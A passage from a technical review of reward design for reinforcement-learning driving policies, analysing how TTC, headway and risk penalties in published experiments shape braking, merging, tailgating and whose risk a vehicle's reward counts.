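$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes plans with a positive A more likely and plans with a negative A less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the designer's weights.

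Suppose all 16 plans for a scene stay on the road and hit nothing. Their safety scores are identical, so they differ only in the weighted average of progress, TTC and comfort. A weight of 0.25 on this average shrinks both the differences and their standard deviation to a quarter of their size, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the differences. A weight of 0.05 would give the same result. In every scene where safety is not at stake, the designer's choice of weight therefore has no effect on how strongly the model learns to go faster.

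Girgis and colleagues fix this by dividing each term by its own standard deviation first and applying the weights afterwards:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\text{mean}(C_k)}{\text{std}(C_k)}$$

A weight of 0.05 now stays at 0.05. The table shows the results for the benchmark's first stage, which uses 450 real scenes. The tuned weights are 0.8 for staying on the road, 0.1 for avoiding collisions and 0.05 each for driving direction and the weighted average. The constrained policies had to avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep to the right direction in 99% of scenes.

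| Training | No at-fault collisions | On the road | Progress | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights, summed rewards | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Equal weights, separately normalised | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned weights, summed rewards | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Tuned weights, separately normalised | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
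| Extended score as the reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraints, summed rewards | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, separately normalised | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Constraints with PPO, another learning algorithm | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

When the rewards were summed with equal weights, training raised progress from 0.836 to 0.968 but lowered the collision score from 0.953 to 0.891, which corresponds to about 28 more scenes with an at-fault collision. This happened even though three of the four weights were for safety rules. Cutting the weight of the progress group from 0.25 to 0.05 left progress at 0.967, as one would expect if the division cancels the weight. With separate normalisation, the same cut reduced progress from 0.954 to 0.890 and improved the collision score.

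The constrained policy with separate normalisation had the best overall score, but it made less progress than the imitation model. Most of its gain came from staying on the road. Its collision score improved by only 0.004, or about two scenes out of 450, and remained well short of the 99% target. The PPO version avoided more collisions but made less progress. It also did slightly better in the second stage of the benchmark, where the vehicle must recover from a disturbed starting position (0.536 against 0.516). These results support the use of constraints more strongly than they support this particular implementation.

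Using the extended score as the reward made the model worse than imitation alone, with both GRPO and PPO. Jaeger and colleagues had good results with multiplication, but their CARLA reward works differently. In that reward, a close call halves the reward for later progress and a crash ends the drive, but the vehicle keeps the reward it has already collected. In the extended score, a single violation reduces the whole plan's score to zero. If all 16 plans for a scene leave the road, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them, even if some nearly stayed on. A designer who multiplies terms should probably keep the factors above zero for any mistake the policy still makes often.

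TTC stayed in the weighted average, with the same weight as progress, rather than becoming a constraint. Girgis and colleagues report no TTC subscore for any of these policies in the main results or the appendix. Equal weight evidently did not stop the summed-reward policies from causing more collisions. One likely reason is that progress varies continuously, so almost any two plans differ in it, whereas the TTC subscore changes only when a plan crosses the threshold. The published numbers do not show whether the constrained policies kept wider margins or only stayed on the road more often. Finding out would require making TTC failure a separate constraint and reporting the collision score alongside it.

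## What the penalty does to the vehicle's own driving

To learn what a surrogate term contributes, researchers have to train the same policy with and without it. Zhu and colleagues didn't do this for their TTC term, and neither did Jaeger and colleagues. Other researchers have, and in most of their experiments the term reduced collisions or kept the vehicle driving for longer. Some of the vehicles also left the road more often, slowed down or failed to merge. Judging by their formulas, the penalties may also cause other problems, such as tailgating, that these experiments didn't test for.

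### Crossing junctions

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues recommended RSS for driving rewards in their 2024 review, and in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) they tested a reward term that uses it. The vehicle had to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, among randomly placed vehicles and obstacles. It had a camera and a laser scanner, and the policy chose a target speed and a position in the lane. The top speed was 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), and a drive ended if the vehicle crashed or left the road.

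The risk term has two equally weighted parts. One penalises the vehicle for entering a fixed zone around another road user, which extends 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other uses a zone based on RSS stopping distances, or TTC when the paths cross. The penalty for entering a zone is

$$P_{risk} = \frac{1}{\left(1 + u_x^{\,p_x} + u_y^{\,p_y}\right)^4}$$

Here u is the clearance between the two vehicles divided by the desired clearance, measured lengthwise (x) and sideways (y). The clearance is the distance between their centres minus the distance at which they touch. The exponents p are 2 or 4, depending on the kind of encounter. With a lengthwise exponent of 4 and the sideways part at zero, the penalty is 1 on contact, 0.79 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance.

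The printed formula gives far too small a penalty when one car is directly behind another. The sideways clearance is then negative, and squaring it gives a large positive number, so for two cars 2 metres wide the fixed-zone penalty never exceeds about 0.00001, however close they are. The code presumably sets negative clearances to zero, and anyone who copies the formula should do the same.

The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk term. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum the scenario allows.

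| Traffic density | Collisions | Off-road exits | Successful drives | Share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% | 72% → 79% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% | 60% → 71% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% | 52% → 63% |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Average speed changed by at most about 0.2 m/s, so the vehicle didn't become safer simply by slowing down. Because only the risk term differs, the result is good evidence that the term as a whole helped, but it doesn't show which part of the term reduced collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues also report no repeated training runs.

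The increase in off-road exits is a real drawback. At the highest density, they rose by about half as much as collisions fell. A likely cause is that the risk term outweighs lane keeping. The policy loses about 0.06 points per step for driving half a lane width off-centre, whereas the fixed-zone penalty alone can reach 0.5, so it gains by moving sideways, towards the edge of the road. The penalties for ending a drive badly don't explain the increase, since the policy loses 50 points for leaving the road and only 37.5 for a collision at 3 m/s. Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase a necessary trade-off, but a larger lane-keeping weight might have avoided some of it.

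Even with the risk term, the vehicle crashed in 20% to 39% of drives. The experiment shows that such a term can improve a vehicle that drives poorly, which is easier than improving one that already drives well.

### Driving in town

An earlier CARLA experiment had more mixed results. In *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in one simulated town and tested it there and in three others. At each step, their baseline reward adds one point for every metre per second of speed. It subtracts 200 points for a collision and smaller amounts for speeding, leaving the lane and sharp steering.

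The new version subtracts another 200 points for every step in which TTC to a vehicle ahead is below a threshold, and 50 for low TTC to the side. A single step below the frontal threshold carries the same penalty as a crash. The new version also adds a small penalty for jerky steering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TTC.

| Test | Steps completed | Off-road rate | Distance driven |
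|---|---|---|---|
| Town03, random routes | 24% → 38% | 21% → 6% | 72 m → 80 m |
| Town03, roundabout | 11% → 35% | 18% → 4% | 46 m → 50 m |
| Town04 | 16% → 49% | 31% → 0% | 220 m → 91 m |
| Town05 | 23% → 39% | 12% → 0% | 123 m → 50 m |
| Town06 | 30% → 63% | 17% → 0% | 144 m → 195 m |

Tang and colleagues don't report a collision rate. A second collision ends the drive, so the higher share of completed steps suggests fewer crashes, but a vehicle can also complete more steps by driving slowly. In Town04, the agent completed three times as many steps but covered less than half the distance. If all drives have the same maximum length, its average speed fell to about a seventh in Town04 and about a quarter in Town05. It was slower in all five tests.

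The new terms also sped up learning. The agent reached an average safe distance of 100 metres after 40 hours of computing instead of 65, and 200 metres after 146 hours. Without the terms, it still hadn't reached 200 metres after 250 hours. But the terms' side effects varied between agents. When Tang and colleagues added them to an agent with a different learning algorithm, its off-road rate at the roundabout rose from 1% to 13%. Their evaluations use five or ten drives each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

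### Joining a platoon

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) trains a simulated vehicle to change lanes and join the back of a platoon, a group of automated vehicles that drive close together at the same speed. Every half second, the vehicle either changes lane or picks one of five accelerations. It loses 100 points if TTC is below 2 seconds when it joins, and 50 if TTC falls below 1 second while it stays in its lane.

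Three algorithms were trained with and without this TTC penalty, with everything else unchanged. In most traffic conditions, the versions with the penalty had fewer collisions. PPO did best, joining the platoon in more than 97.5% of attempts and colliding in less than 1% at every traffic level. The other two, DQN and its variant DDQN, choose actions by estimating the value of each one. When the platoon lane was busy, many more of their attempts to join failed with the penalty than without it.

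### Why the term helps, and how large it should be

Part of the benefit probably comes from faster learning. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) rewards simulated traffic for endangering the ego vehicle. Removing only the TTC term from that reward lowered the ego-collision score from 0.71 to 0.51 and the share of TTC values below 3 seconds from 10.0% to 7.1%. The collision scores vary so much that their ranges overlap, but the result fits the idea that TTC guides a learner towards crashes it would rarely find by chance. Used as a penalty, TTC should guide a learner away from them.

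A collision term can also widen margins without a TTC penalty. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a driving model on moments when a human took over, reports that removing the collision reward clearly lowered average TTC. So a rise in TTC during training doesn't show that a TTC term is necessary.

The junction, town and platoon experiments each compare a penalty weight of zero with one chosen weight, so they can't show whether a smaller penalty would have kept most of the gains with fewer side effects. *CARE-Drive* (2026) comes closer by testing three weights for a safety-dependent progress reward added to the PDM score. The final PDM score was 88.74 without the addition, 88.84 at a weight of 1, and slightly below 88.74 at a weight of 2. These differences are tiny, and the test doesn't isolate the weight of TTC.

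### Following closely at matched speed

A TTC penalty has no effect on a vehicle that tailgates at matched speed, as in Scene A. The vehicle can even get into this position without a penalty. If it keeps TTC exactly at the threshold τ, its closing speed is always the gap divided by τ, so a starting gap d₀ shrinks as

$$d(t) = d_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

With a 4-second threshold, the vehicle can close from 60 metres to 10 in about 7 seconds, moving 50 metres further along the route.

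That small gain may be enough to make the 10-metre gap the higher-scoring choice. Suppose progress earns one point per metre and the lead vehicle brakes hard enough to cause a crash in one drive out of 1,000. Leaving aside the progress lost after a crash, the crash penalty would have to exceed 50,000 points, the reward for 50 kilometres of driving, to make the 10-metre gap a bad choice.

This is a deduction from the formula. None of the three experiments that compared driving with and without a TTC penalty measured following distance at matched speed. The signalised-intersection policies kept shorter gaps than human drivers at about the same TTC, but their reward also favours a particular gap, so the TTC penalty may not be the cause.

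The usual remedy is to penalise short headway as well. Delavari and colleagues describe CARLA rewards that use headway terms to discourage tailgating and TTC terms to discourage imminent collisions. But headway terms also penalise the ego vehicle when other drivers cut in. If a faster car moves in 15 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, headway drops to 0.75 seconds, although the gap is already growing. The reward then penalises the ego vehicle for the other driver's manoeuvre and encourages it to brake unnecessarily. Ignoring the first few seconds after a cut-in would help, but it would also leave tailgating unpenalised during that time.

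### Hovering just above the threshold

When the penalty is zero above the threshold τ, extra margin earns no reward. If the reward also favours speed, it encourages the policy to drive as close to the threshold as possible. Against a stationary queue, holding TTC at τ requires braking at v/τ, which is twice the DRAC. At 20 m/s with a 4-second threshold, the vehicle starts by braking at 5 m/s², then gradually eases off. The TTC penalty doesn't discourage this braking, though a comfort penalty may.

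This is unsafe because the threshold was supposed to leave a margin for errors, and this policy uses up that margin. A small error in the measured speed, or light braking by the vehicle ahead, takes the policy below the threshold.

Yin and colleagues' results are some evidence that trained policies learn where penalties stop. Their reward doesn't penalise distances of 10 to 20 metres to the platoon just after the lane change, and the average distances mostly fell in this range. The averages were somewhat longer when the platoon lane had little traffic. This shows that the policies found the unpenalised range, but not that they stayed close to its lower limit, and it concerns distance rather than TTC. In the toy world of Girgis and colleagues, the violation rate did rise towards the permitted limit, but that world has no vehicles.

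Zhu and colleagues compared thresholds from 1 to 9 seconds and found no huge difference. This is evidence against hovering, because a policy that hovered just above the threshold should have driven differently when the threshold changed. The headway term in their reward may explain the result, since a vehicle that holds a steady headway rarely gets near any TTC threshold. A direct test would plot the TTC values of a trained policy, look for a cluster just above the threshold, and retrain with a different threshold to see whether the cluster moves.

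Designers can reduce hovering with a penalty that starts well above the dangerous range and grows gradually, but this penalty also applies to much ordinary driving, including normal stops.

### Braking early for ordinary queues

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary queue at 15 m/s and wants to stop 2 metres behind it. A driver who brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² starts braking 58 metres from the queue. TTC is already 3.9 seconds at that point, so a 4-second threshold penalises nearly the whole stop. To avoid the penalty, the vehicle has to slow down in proportion to the remaining gap and creep over the last few metres.

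| Approach from 105 metres away | Slowing starts at | First braking | Time to reach 2 metres from the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop at 2 m/s² | 58 m | 2 m/s² | 11 s |
| Keeps TTC at 4 seconds | 60 m | 3.8 m/s² | 17 s |
| Keeps TTC at 7 seconds | 105 m | 2.1 m/s² | 28 s |

The incentive to creep depends on the size of the penalty. With the 200-point penalty of Tang and colleagues, an assumed threshold of 4 seconds and ten steps a second, the ordinary stop spends about 74 steps below the threshold and loses 14,800 points, equal to the penalty for 74 crashes. Driving straight into the queue would lose only 8,200 points up to the moment of impact, because it ends sooner. Creeping takes longer but incurs no penalty, so it is the best choice under this reward.

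Other penalty shapes can instead favour late braking. Zhu and colleagues' logarithmic penalty does so when future rewards aren't discounted, so a designer can't assume that a TTC penalty makes braking more cautious.

The low speeds in Town04 and Town05 would be expected from a penalty that is so large for ordinary approaches, but Tang and colleagues don't report how their agent approached queues, and it could have been slow for other reasons. They acknowledge that the added terms make it conservative, and they reduce this by also training it on recordings of a human driver. Distance then rose from 91 to 159 metres in Town04 and from 50 to 117 in Town05, but the off-road rate also rose again, from zero to 3% and 12% respectively.

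Penalising DRAC instead of TTC would address the cause. The ordinary stop never requires braking harder than 2 m/s², so a penalty that starts at 3 m/s² doesn't affect it. The reward would still need a headway term to discourage tailgating.

### Refusing merges and overtakes

Merging often involves a second or two of low TTC, which a policy can avoid by not merging. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*. Their rule-based vehicle joins a main road only if TTC and the time gap to the car behind both exceed set thresholds, and otherwise gives way. They tested each threshold setting in 100 simulated drives.

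With low thresholds, the vehicle made a car on the main road brake hard in almost half the drives. With higher ones, this happened less often but the vehicle gave way more. Arbabi and colleagues chose the median values from recorded merges, which were a TTC of 5.6 seconds and a gap of 2.5 seconds. These results come from a rule that doesn't learn and that the vehicle obeys exactly, so a trained policy may treat a threshold differently.

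The same paper describes a planner that simulates possible futures and picks the manoeuvre with the highest expected reward. Completing the merge adds 5 points, each decision to delay subtracts 0.3, and each state with TTC below 3.3 seconds or a gap below 1.3 seconds subtracts 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever totals −0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = −3 points. Merging immediately with one unsafe state gives 5 − 10 = −5, so a planner that predicts no safe gap gets the highest reward by never merging.

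The large penalty was justified because it keeps the planner away from near-collisions. The planner predicts other drivers with a model that learned from recordings without collisions, and Arbabi and colleagues found the model's predictions unreliable when a collision was close. A smaller penalty would make the planner merge more readily, but also rely more on these predictions.

The platoon experiment shows refusals, or something close to them, in trained policies. When the platoon lane carried 2,000 vehicles an hour, DQN and DDQN with the TTC penalty completed fewer than 90% of joins in several tests. Failures did not rise in this way without the penalty.

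The reward helps to explain this. The vehicle earns 100 points for joining, loses 50 for failing to join and loses 10,000 for a collision. Suppose the only available gap has a TTC below 2 seconds and a 0.5% chance of a crash. Without the TTC penalty, taking the gap earns about 100 − (0.005 × 10,000) = 50 points on average. With the penalty, it scores about −50, the same as failing to join. DQN and DDQN use a discount factor of 0.9 per half-second decision, so a failure a few seconds away counts for less than 50, and waiting becomes the better choice.

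But the incentive can't fully explain the failures, because PPO had the same reward and still joined more than 97.5% of the time. The failures also include joins in the wrong position. DQN and DDQN may have learned poor estimates of which gaps were worth taking.

As an alternative, Yin and colleagues removed the TTC penalty from training and added a safety shield, a rule that blocks a lane change if TTC is below 2 seconds. The shield also checks speed changes in the original lane against a 1-second limit. The table shows the results with 2,000 vehicles an hour in both lanes.

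| Algorithm with shield | Joined | Abandoned | Failed | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DDQN | 95.5% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| PPO | 96.8% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The shield nearly eliminated collisions by blocking risky joins, some of which would have succeeded. PPO joined slightly more often with the penalty than with the shield, but its collision rate was also slightly higher. The shield looks like the better choice for a vehicle that can try again a minute later, but abandoning a merge can also be dangerous if the vehicle is about to run out of lane.

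Overtaking should cause similar problems, though none of these experiments tested it. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s behind a lorry at 20 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so to keep TTC above 4 seconds, the vehicle has to leave the lane before the gap falls below 20 metres. If a lane change takes 4 seconds, it has to start 40 metres back. When traffic in the next lane is dense, there may be no space then, and a policy with a heavy TTC penalty would slow down and stay behind the lorry. Li and colleagues warn of this outcome for safety and guidance terms in general.

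If the penalty depends on how long and how far TTC drops, the penalty for a short dip is small, so the vehicle merges and overtakes more. The penalty for some dangerous dips is also too small to deter the vehicle. Before training, the designer can compare the penalty for a typical merge with the reward for completing it, as in the two merging examples.

### Standing still

A parked vehicle isn't closing on anything ahead, so it never receives a frontal TTC penalty. It can therefore score higher than a moving vehicle whose TTC often drops below the threshold. In Tang and colleagues' reward function, a vehicle at 8 m/s gets 8 points per step and loses 200 for each step with a low frontal TTC. If its TTC is below the threshold in more than 4% of steps, it would score higher by stopping. At 2 m/s the limit is 1%. An untrained policy in traffic could easily exceed either figure.

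The reward also subtracts 0.1 points at every step to discourage standing still. This deduction has very little effect, because a moving vehicle loses the same 0.1 points. It favours moving only if moving ends the drive sooner.

The results don't show a surrogate term making a trained policy stay still. One of the comparison agents in the same paper covered 0.01 metres on average with the original reward, and 43 metres once Tang and colleagues added the TTC and steering terms. In the junction experiment, up to 1% of drives ran out of time without the risk term and none did with it, even though that reward doesn't penalize the vehicle for waiting until time runs out.

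The published cases of inactive policies have causes other than a surrogate safety penalty. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), raising the collision penalty from 50 to 1,000 points led to policies that often didn't attempt a turn or merge. The near-zero speeds in *DriveMind* came from a reward containing only a collision penalty. *CaRL* uses experiments to trace waiting at green lights to a speed reward.

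A designer who still wants to discourage parking can multiply the progress reward by a TTC factor with a minimum above zero, such as the 0.1 used in *Beyond Policy Support*. That paper also subtracts a separate penalty when TTC is near-critical, so a step's total reward is negative if the penalty exceeds the remaining progress reward. Without this penalty, moving would always earn at least as much as parking until a crash, but the vehicle would keep at least a tenth of its progress reward no matter how low TTC fell, and only the crash penalty would discourage it from closing the last few metres.

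## Deciding whose risk the penalty counts

Abouelazm and colleagues give a general TTC penalty that does not specify which road users it covers. In car following, it usually covers only the vehicle ahead. A policy can then improve its score by increasing the risk to others, such as by braking hard in front of a following vehicle, cutting in, or holding its course until a pedestrian or cyclist gives way.

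### Braking hard in front of a follower

Suppose the ego vehicle and its follower both drive at 25 m/s, 15 metres apart. The lead vehicle, 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, drives at 15 m/s, so TTC to it is 4 seconds. The follower takes 1 second to react. The table compares hard and moderate braking after that second, using Zhu and colleagues' logarithmic penalty with its 7-second threshold.

| After one second | Ego brakes at 6 m/s² | Ego brakes at 3 m/s² |
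|---|---|---|
| Ego's TTC to the lead vehicle | 8.25 s | 4.5 s |
| Follower's TTC to the ego vehicle | 2.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Penalty counting only the TTC ahead | 0 | −0.44 |
| Penalty counting both TTCs | −1.25 | −0.88 |

The forward-only penalty ranks hard braking above gentler braking, but the ranking reverses when the penalty also counts the risk from behind. The hard braking is unnecessary, because the ego vehicle can avoid the lead vehicle by decelerating at only 1.25 m/s².

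The difference grows over the whole manoeuvre. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps braking at the same rate until it matches the lead vehicle's speed, and the follower, after its one-second delay, brakes at 4 m/s² until it reaches that speed too. At ten steps a second, the forward-only penalty totals about 3 points for the hard braking and 8 for the moderate braking. Counting risk both ahead and behind gives about 55 and 13. The follower ends up 0.8 metres behind the ego vehicle after the hard braking and 9 metres behind it after the moderate braking.

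If the following driver is looking at a phone and takes 2 seconds to react, their car needs to brake at 4.3 m/s² behind the moderately braking vehicle, which is hard but possible. Behind the other vehicle it needs to brake at 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can do.

Other reward terms may discourage hard braking because it is uncomfortable and loses speed, but they discourage it equally whether the road behind is empty or a car is following 15 metres back. A forward-only reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to account for traffic behind it.

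Zhu and colleagues' policy, limited to 3 m/s², could not have braked this way. Their simulator also had no following vehicle. Without one, the automated car is never hit from behind during training, so even a large collision penalty can't train the policy to avoid such crashes.

### Cutting in and making others give way

A lane change can remove a forward TTC penalty at once. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, 20 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s, so TTC is 4 seconds. The next lane is empty ahead, but a car in that lane is 20 metres back, travelling at 35 m/s. If the ego vehicle moves over, its forward TTC becomes infinite. The approaching car now has a TTC of 2 seconds, and if its driver takes a second to react, it has to brake at 5 m/s².

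Pedestrians and cyclists can be worse off for a similar reason. Many rewards calculate TTC only to whatever is in the ego vehicle's lane. For example, a pedestrian may be waiting to step onto a crossing 30 metres ahead of an ego vehicle driving at 10 m/s. If the vehicle doesn't slow down, the pedestrian stays on the kerb, the lane remains empty and the penalty is zero. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to let the pedestrian cross, a second later it is 21 metres from the crossing, moving at 8 m/s, and the pedestrian is in its lane. TTC is 2.6 seconds, and the logarithmic penalty for that step is 0.98 points.

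So the vehicle is penalized for yielding to the pedestrian. A two-dimensional TTC that predicts the pedestrian's path would often avoid this penalty, since the pedestrian will have left the lane before the vehicle arrives. But it still wouldn't penalize the vehicle for making the pedestrian wait. PET doesn't capture that either if researchers calculate it only when the pedestrian crosses in front of the vehicle.

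### Rewards that include other vehicles

The most direct remedy is to add a term for the vehicle behind. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* does this with headway. Its risk term, as printed, is

$$r_{risk} = -0.5\,e^{h_{front}} - 0.5\,e^{h_{rear}}$$

Here h_front is the ego vehicle's headway to the vehicle ahead and h_rear is the follower's headway to the ego vehicle, both in seconds.

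The printed formula has the wrong sign. The text describes a negative exponential, which would shrink as headway grows, but the exponents are positive. As printed, each part subtracts 1.4 points at a headway of 1 second and 10 points at 3 seconds, so the policy would earn more reward by tailgating and by letting others tailgate it. A follower 150 metres back at 25 m/s would lower the reward by about 200 points per step, ten times the crash penalty. The code presumably has the minus sign, because the trained vehicle learned to avoid collisions in two emergency tests. With the minus sign, each part subtracts 0.18 points at 1 second and 0.02 at 3 seconds.

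Even with the correct sign, the rear term is weak, since it never exceeds 0.5 points per step, while driving at the speed limit earns 1.5. It also doesn't depend on how fast the follower is closing in. In the three-vehicle example, one second of hard braking reduces the follower's headway from 0.6 seconds to 0.48, and moderate braking reduces it to 0.54. The penalty is therefore almost the same in both cases, even though the follower's TTC is less than half as long under hard braking. A rear headway term is better suited to cut-ins, where the gap itself suddenly becomes short.

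*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025), a study of several vehicles sharing a road, uses what it calls a defensive-driving reward. The penalty grows with the square of the relative speed between neighbouring vehicles and with the inverse of the distance between them. It is smaller for neighbours in more distant lanes, and the formula also takes into account whether each neighbour is in front or behind. Constants aside, squared relative speed divided by distance is twice the DRAC, so the term roughly measures how hard one of the two vehicles would have to brake.

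The cooperative design in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* goes furthest. A roadside computer controls all the connected vehicles at a junction and receives one shared reward. The TTC term adds up a penalty for every pair of vehicles i and j within a set radius:

$$r_{safety} = -2\sum_{(i,j)} e^{-TTC_{ij}/3}$$

A pair with a TTC of 1 second lowers the reward by 1.43 points, and a pair with a TTC of 6 seconds lowers it by 0.27. The penalty has no threshold, so it shrinks gradually as TTC increases.

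This table applies each design to the three-vehicle example after one second of braking. For the pairwise design, it includes only the two pairs that contain the ego vehicle, because the third pair is the same in both columns.

| Penalty | Ego brakes at 6 m/s² | Ego brakes at 3 m/s² | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of TTC, ahead only | 0 | −0.44 | Hard braking |
| Logarithm of TTC, both sides | −1.25 | −0.88 | Moderate |
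| Exponential headway, both sides, sign corrected | −0.40 | −0.41 | Hard braking, barely |
| Squared relative speed over distance, both sides | −3.5 | −2.2 | Moderate |
| Exponential TTC, both pairs | −1.15 | −0.89 | Moderate |

The choice of measure matters as much for the risk behind the vehicle as for the risk in front. In this case, all the penalties that use closing speed protect the following vehicle, but the headway penalty doesn't, even though it includes a term for that vehicle.

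The pairwise formula also uses the absolute value of relative speed, so it can't distinguish two vehicles driving apart from two driving towards each other. A pair 20 metres apart and separating at 10 m/s gets a TTC of 2 seconds and a penalty of 1.03 points, although the vehicles are not on a collision course. Counting only pairs that are getting closer would fix this.

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of vehicles, from 15 pairs for six vehicles to 190 for twenty. The progress reward grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles, so in denser traffic the safety term becomes larger relative to progress unless the radius excludes most pairs. The formula covers only pairs of vehicles, so it omits pedestrians and cyclists, although protecting them is one of the system's stated aims.

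In simulations of three Japanese junctions, the controller had fewer conflicts, shorter travel times and lower average DRAC than two other driving systems. The controller drove six of the 20 vehicles in each simulation. It is hard to tell from these results how much the pairwise term contributed, because the other systems differed from the controller in almost everything and the paper didn't test the controller without the term.

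### What counting the follower costs

The roadside controller can respond to a short gap between two connected vehicles by slowing the rear one. A single ego vehicle controls only its own driving but is also penalized for its follower's.

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at the speed limit of 25 m/s and a car comes up behind it at 30 m/s. When the gap is 15 metres, the follower's TTC is 3 seconds, and a two-sided logarithmic penalty subtracts 0.85 points per step. To get the TTC above 7 seconds, the ego vehicle would have to drive at nearly 28 m/s, about 10 km/h over the limit. A tailgater can therefore dictate the ego vehicle's speed. If there is also a vehicle ahead, the ego vehicle may move closer to it to give the tailgater more room.

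A two-sided penalty causes a more serious problem in an emergency. If a child runs into the road, the ego vehicle should brake as hard as it can, even with a car close behind, and the penalty discourages this. It probably won't outweigh a large collision penalty, but if that collision penalty is the same for hitting the child as for being bumped from behind, the reward doesn't favor being bumped over hitting the child.

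A designer could give the follower's risk a lower weight because the driver behind usually chooses the gap and is usually held legally responsible for a rear-end crash. But the crash can also injure people in the ego vehicle, and a driver who has just been cut off didn't choose the gap.

A better penalty counts only the risk that the ego vehicle adds. The simulator can compare the follower's TTC with what it would have been if the ego vehicle had kept its speed and lane. For the tailgater at 30 m/s, the TTC would have been 3 seconds anyway, so the ego vehicle receives no penalty. In the three-vehicle example, it would have been infinite, so the ego vehicle receives the whole penalty for the drop to 2 seconds. The designer then has to exempt braking that the traffic ahead requires, for example by penalizing only braking harder than the DRAC. This method takes more computation than a plain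 TTC term and is only as accurate as the prediction of what the TTC would have been.

Traffic simulators have long used a similar idea for lane changes. The MOBIL rule, whose name refers to minimising the braking that a lane change causes, allows a change if

$$\Delta a_{self} + p\,(\Delta a_{new} + \Delta a_{old}) > \text{threshold}$$

Each Δa is the change in acceleration that the lane change would cause for the vehicle moving over, its new follower or its old one. The politeness factor p sets how much the followers count. If a lane change lets a vehicle accelerate by 1 m/s² more but makes the new follower brake by 3 m/s², the left side is +0.1 with p = 0.3 and −0.5 with p = 0.5. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, set p between 0.1 and 0.3 for their simulated drivers as part of a deliberately aggressive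 traffic mix.

The same expression could serve as a reward term, with p explicitly setting the weight given to other people's braking. It would discourage cutting in front of the car travelling at 35 m/s without making the ego vehicle speed up for a tailgater. However, it needs a model of how the followers would react, and it measures inconvenience more directly than danger.

All these terms also require policy inputs that cover the road behind the vehicle. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* gives its policy the position and speed of six surrounding vehicles, three of them to the rear. If the inputs cover only the road ahead, a rear penalty looks like random noise to the learner. It may then learn to brake less in general, because it can't detect when somebody is close behind.

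### Sharing the harm in an emergency

When a crash may be unavoidable, the designer has to compare collisions as well as margins. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, train the middle vehicle in a line of three for this situation. The lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the rear vehicle does the same after a delay, and the middle vehicle chooses how to brake. The objective adds up the harm to all three, plus a penalty for jerk. For a collision between two vehicles, the harm to the first is

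$$H_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v_{rel}^2$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two vehicles, and v_rel is the difference in their speeds at impact. The formula for the harm to the second vehicle has m₁ in the numerator instead. When a 15,000 kg lorry hits a 1,500 kg car, the car therefore suffers 91% of the harm.

Wang and colleagues point out that full braking isn't always the least harmful choice. For example, three cars might be driving at 20 m/s, 12 metres apart, when the first brakes at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle is in the middle. It reacts after half a second and can brake at up to 8 m/s², while the last car reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes fully, it stops about 10 metres behind the first car, but the last car hits it with a speed difference of 7.7 m/s. The harm is 60, half of it to each car if they weigh the same. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5.9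 m/s² instead, there is no collision. It stops about 1 metre behind the first car, and the last car stops nearly 3 metres behind it.

A forward-only penalty would favour full braking here too, since it keeps more room in front. Adding a rear TTC term isn't enough to find the better solution, because the ego vehicle also needs to know how hard the others can brake and when the last car will start braking. Wang and colleagues assume that the vehicles send each other this information. Their learned policy avoided some collisions that an earlier method, which brakes at one constant rate, did not. Combining the two methods was more reliable than using the learned policy alone.

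The two shares in the harm formula always add up to v_rel², whatever the masses, so for a given speed difference at impact, the total is the same whether a car hits a lorry or a pedestrian. That may be acceptable for vehicles following each other, which is the case the formula covers, but an extension to junctions should give people outside vehicles a much larger weight.

### At-fault rules

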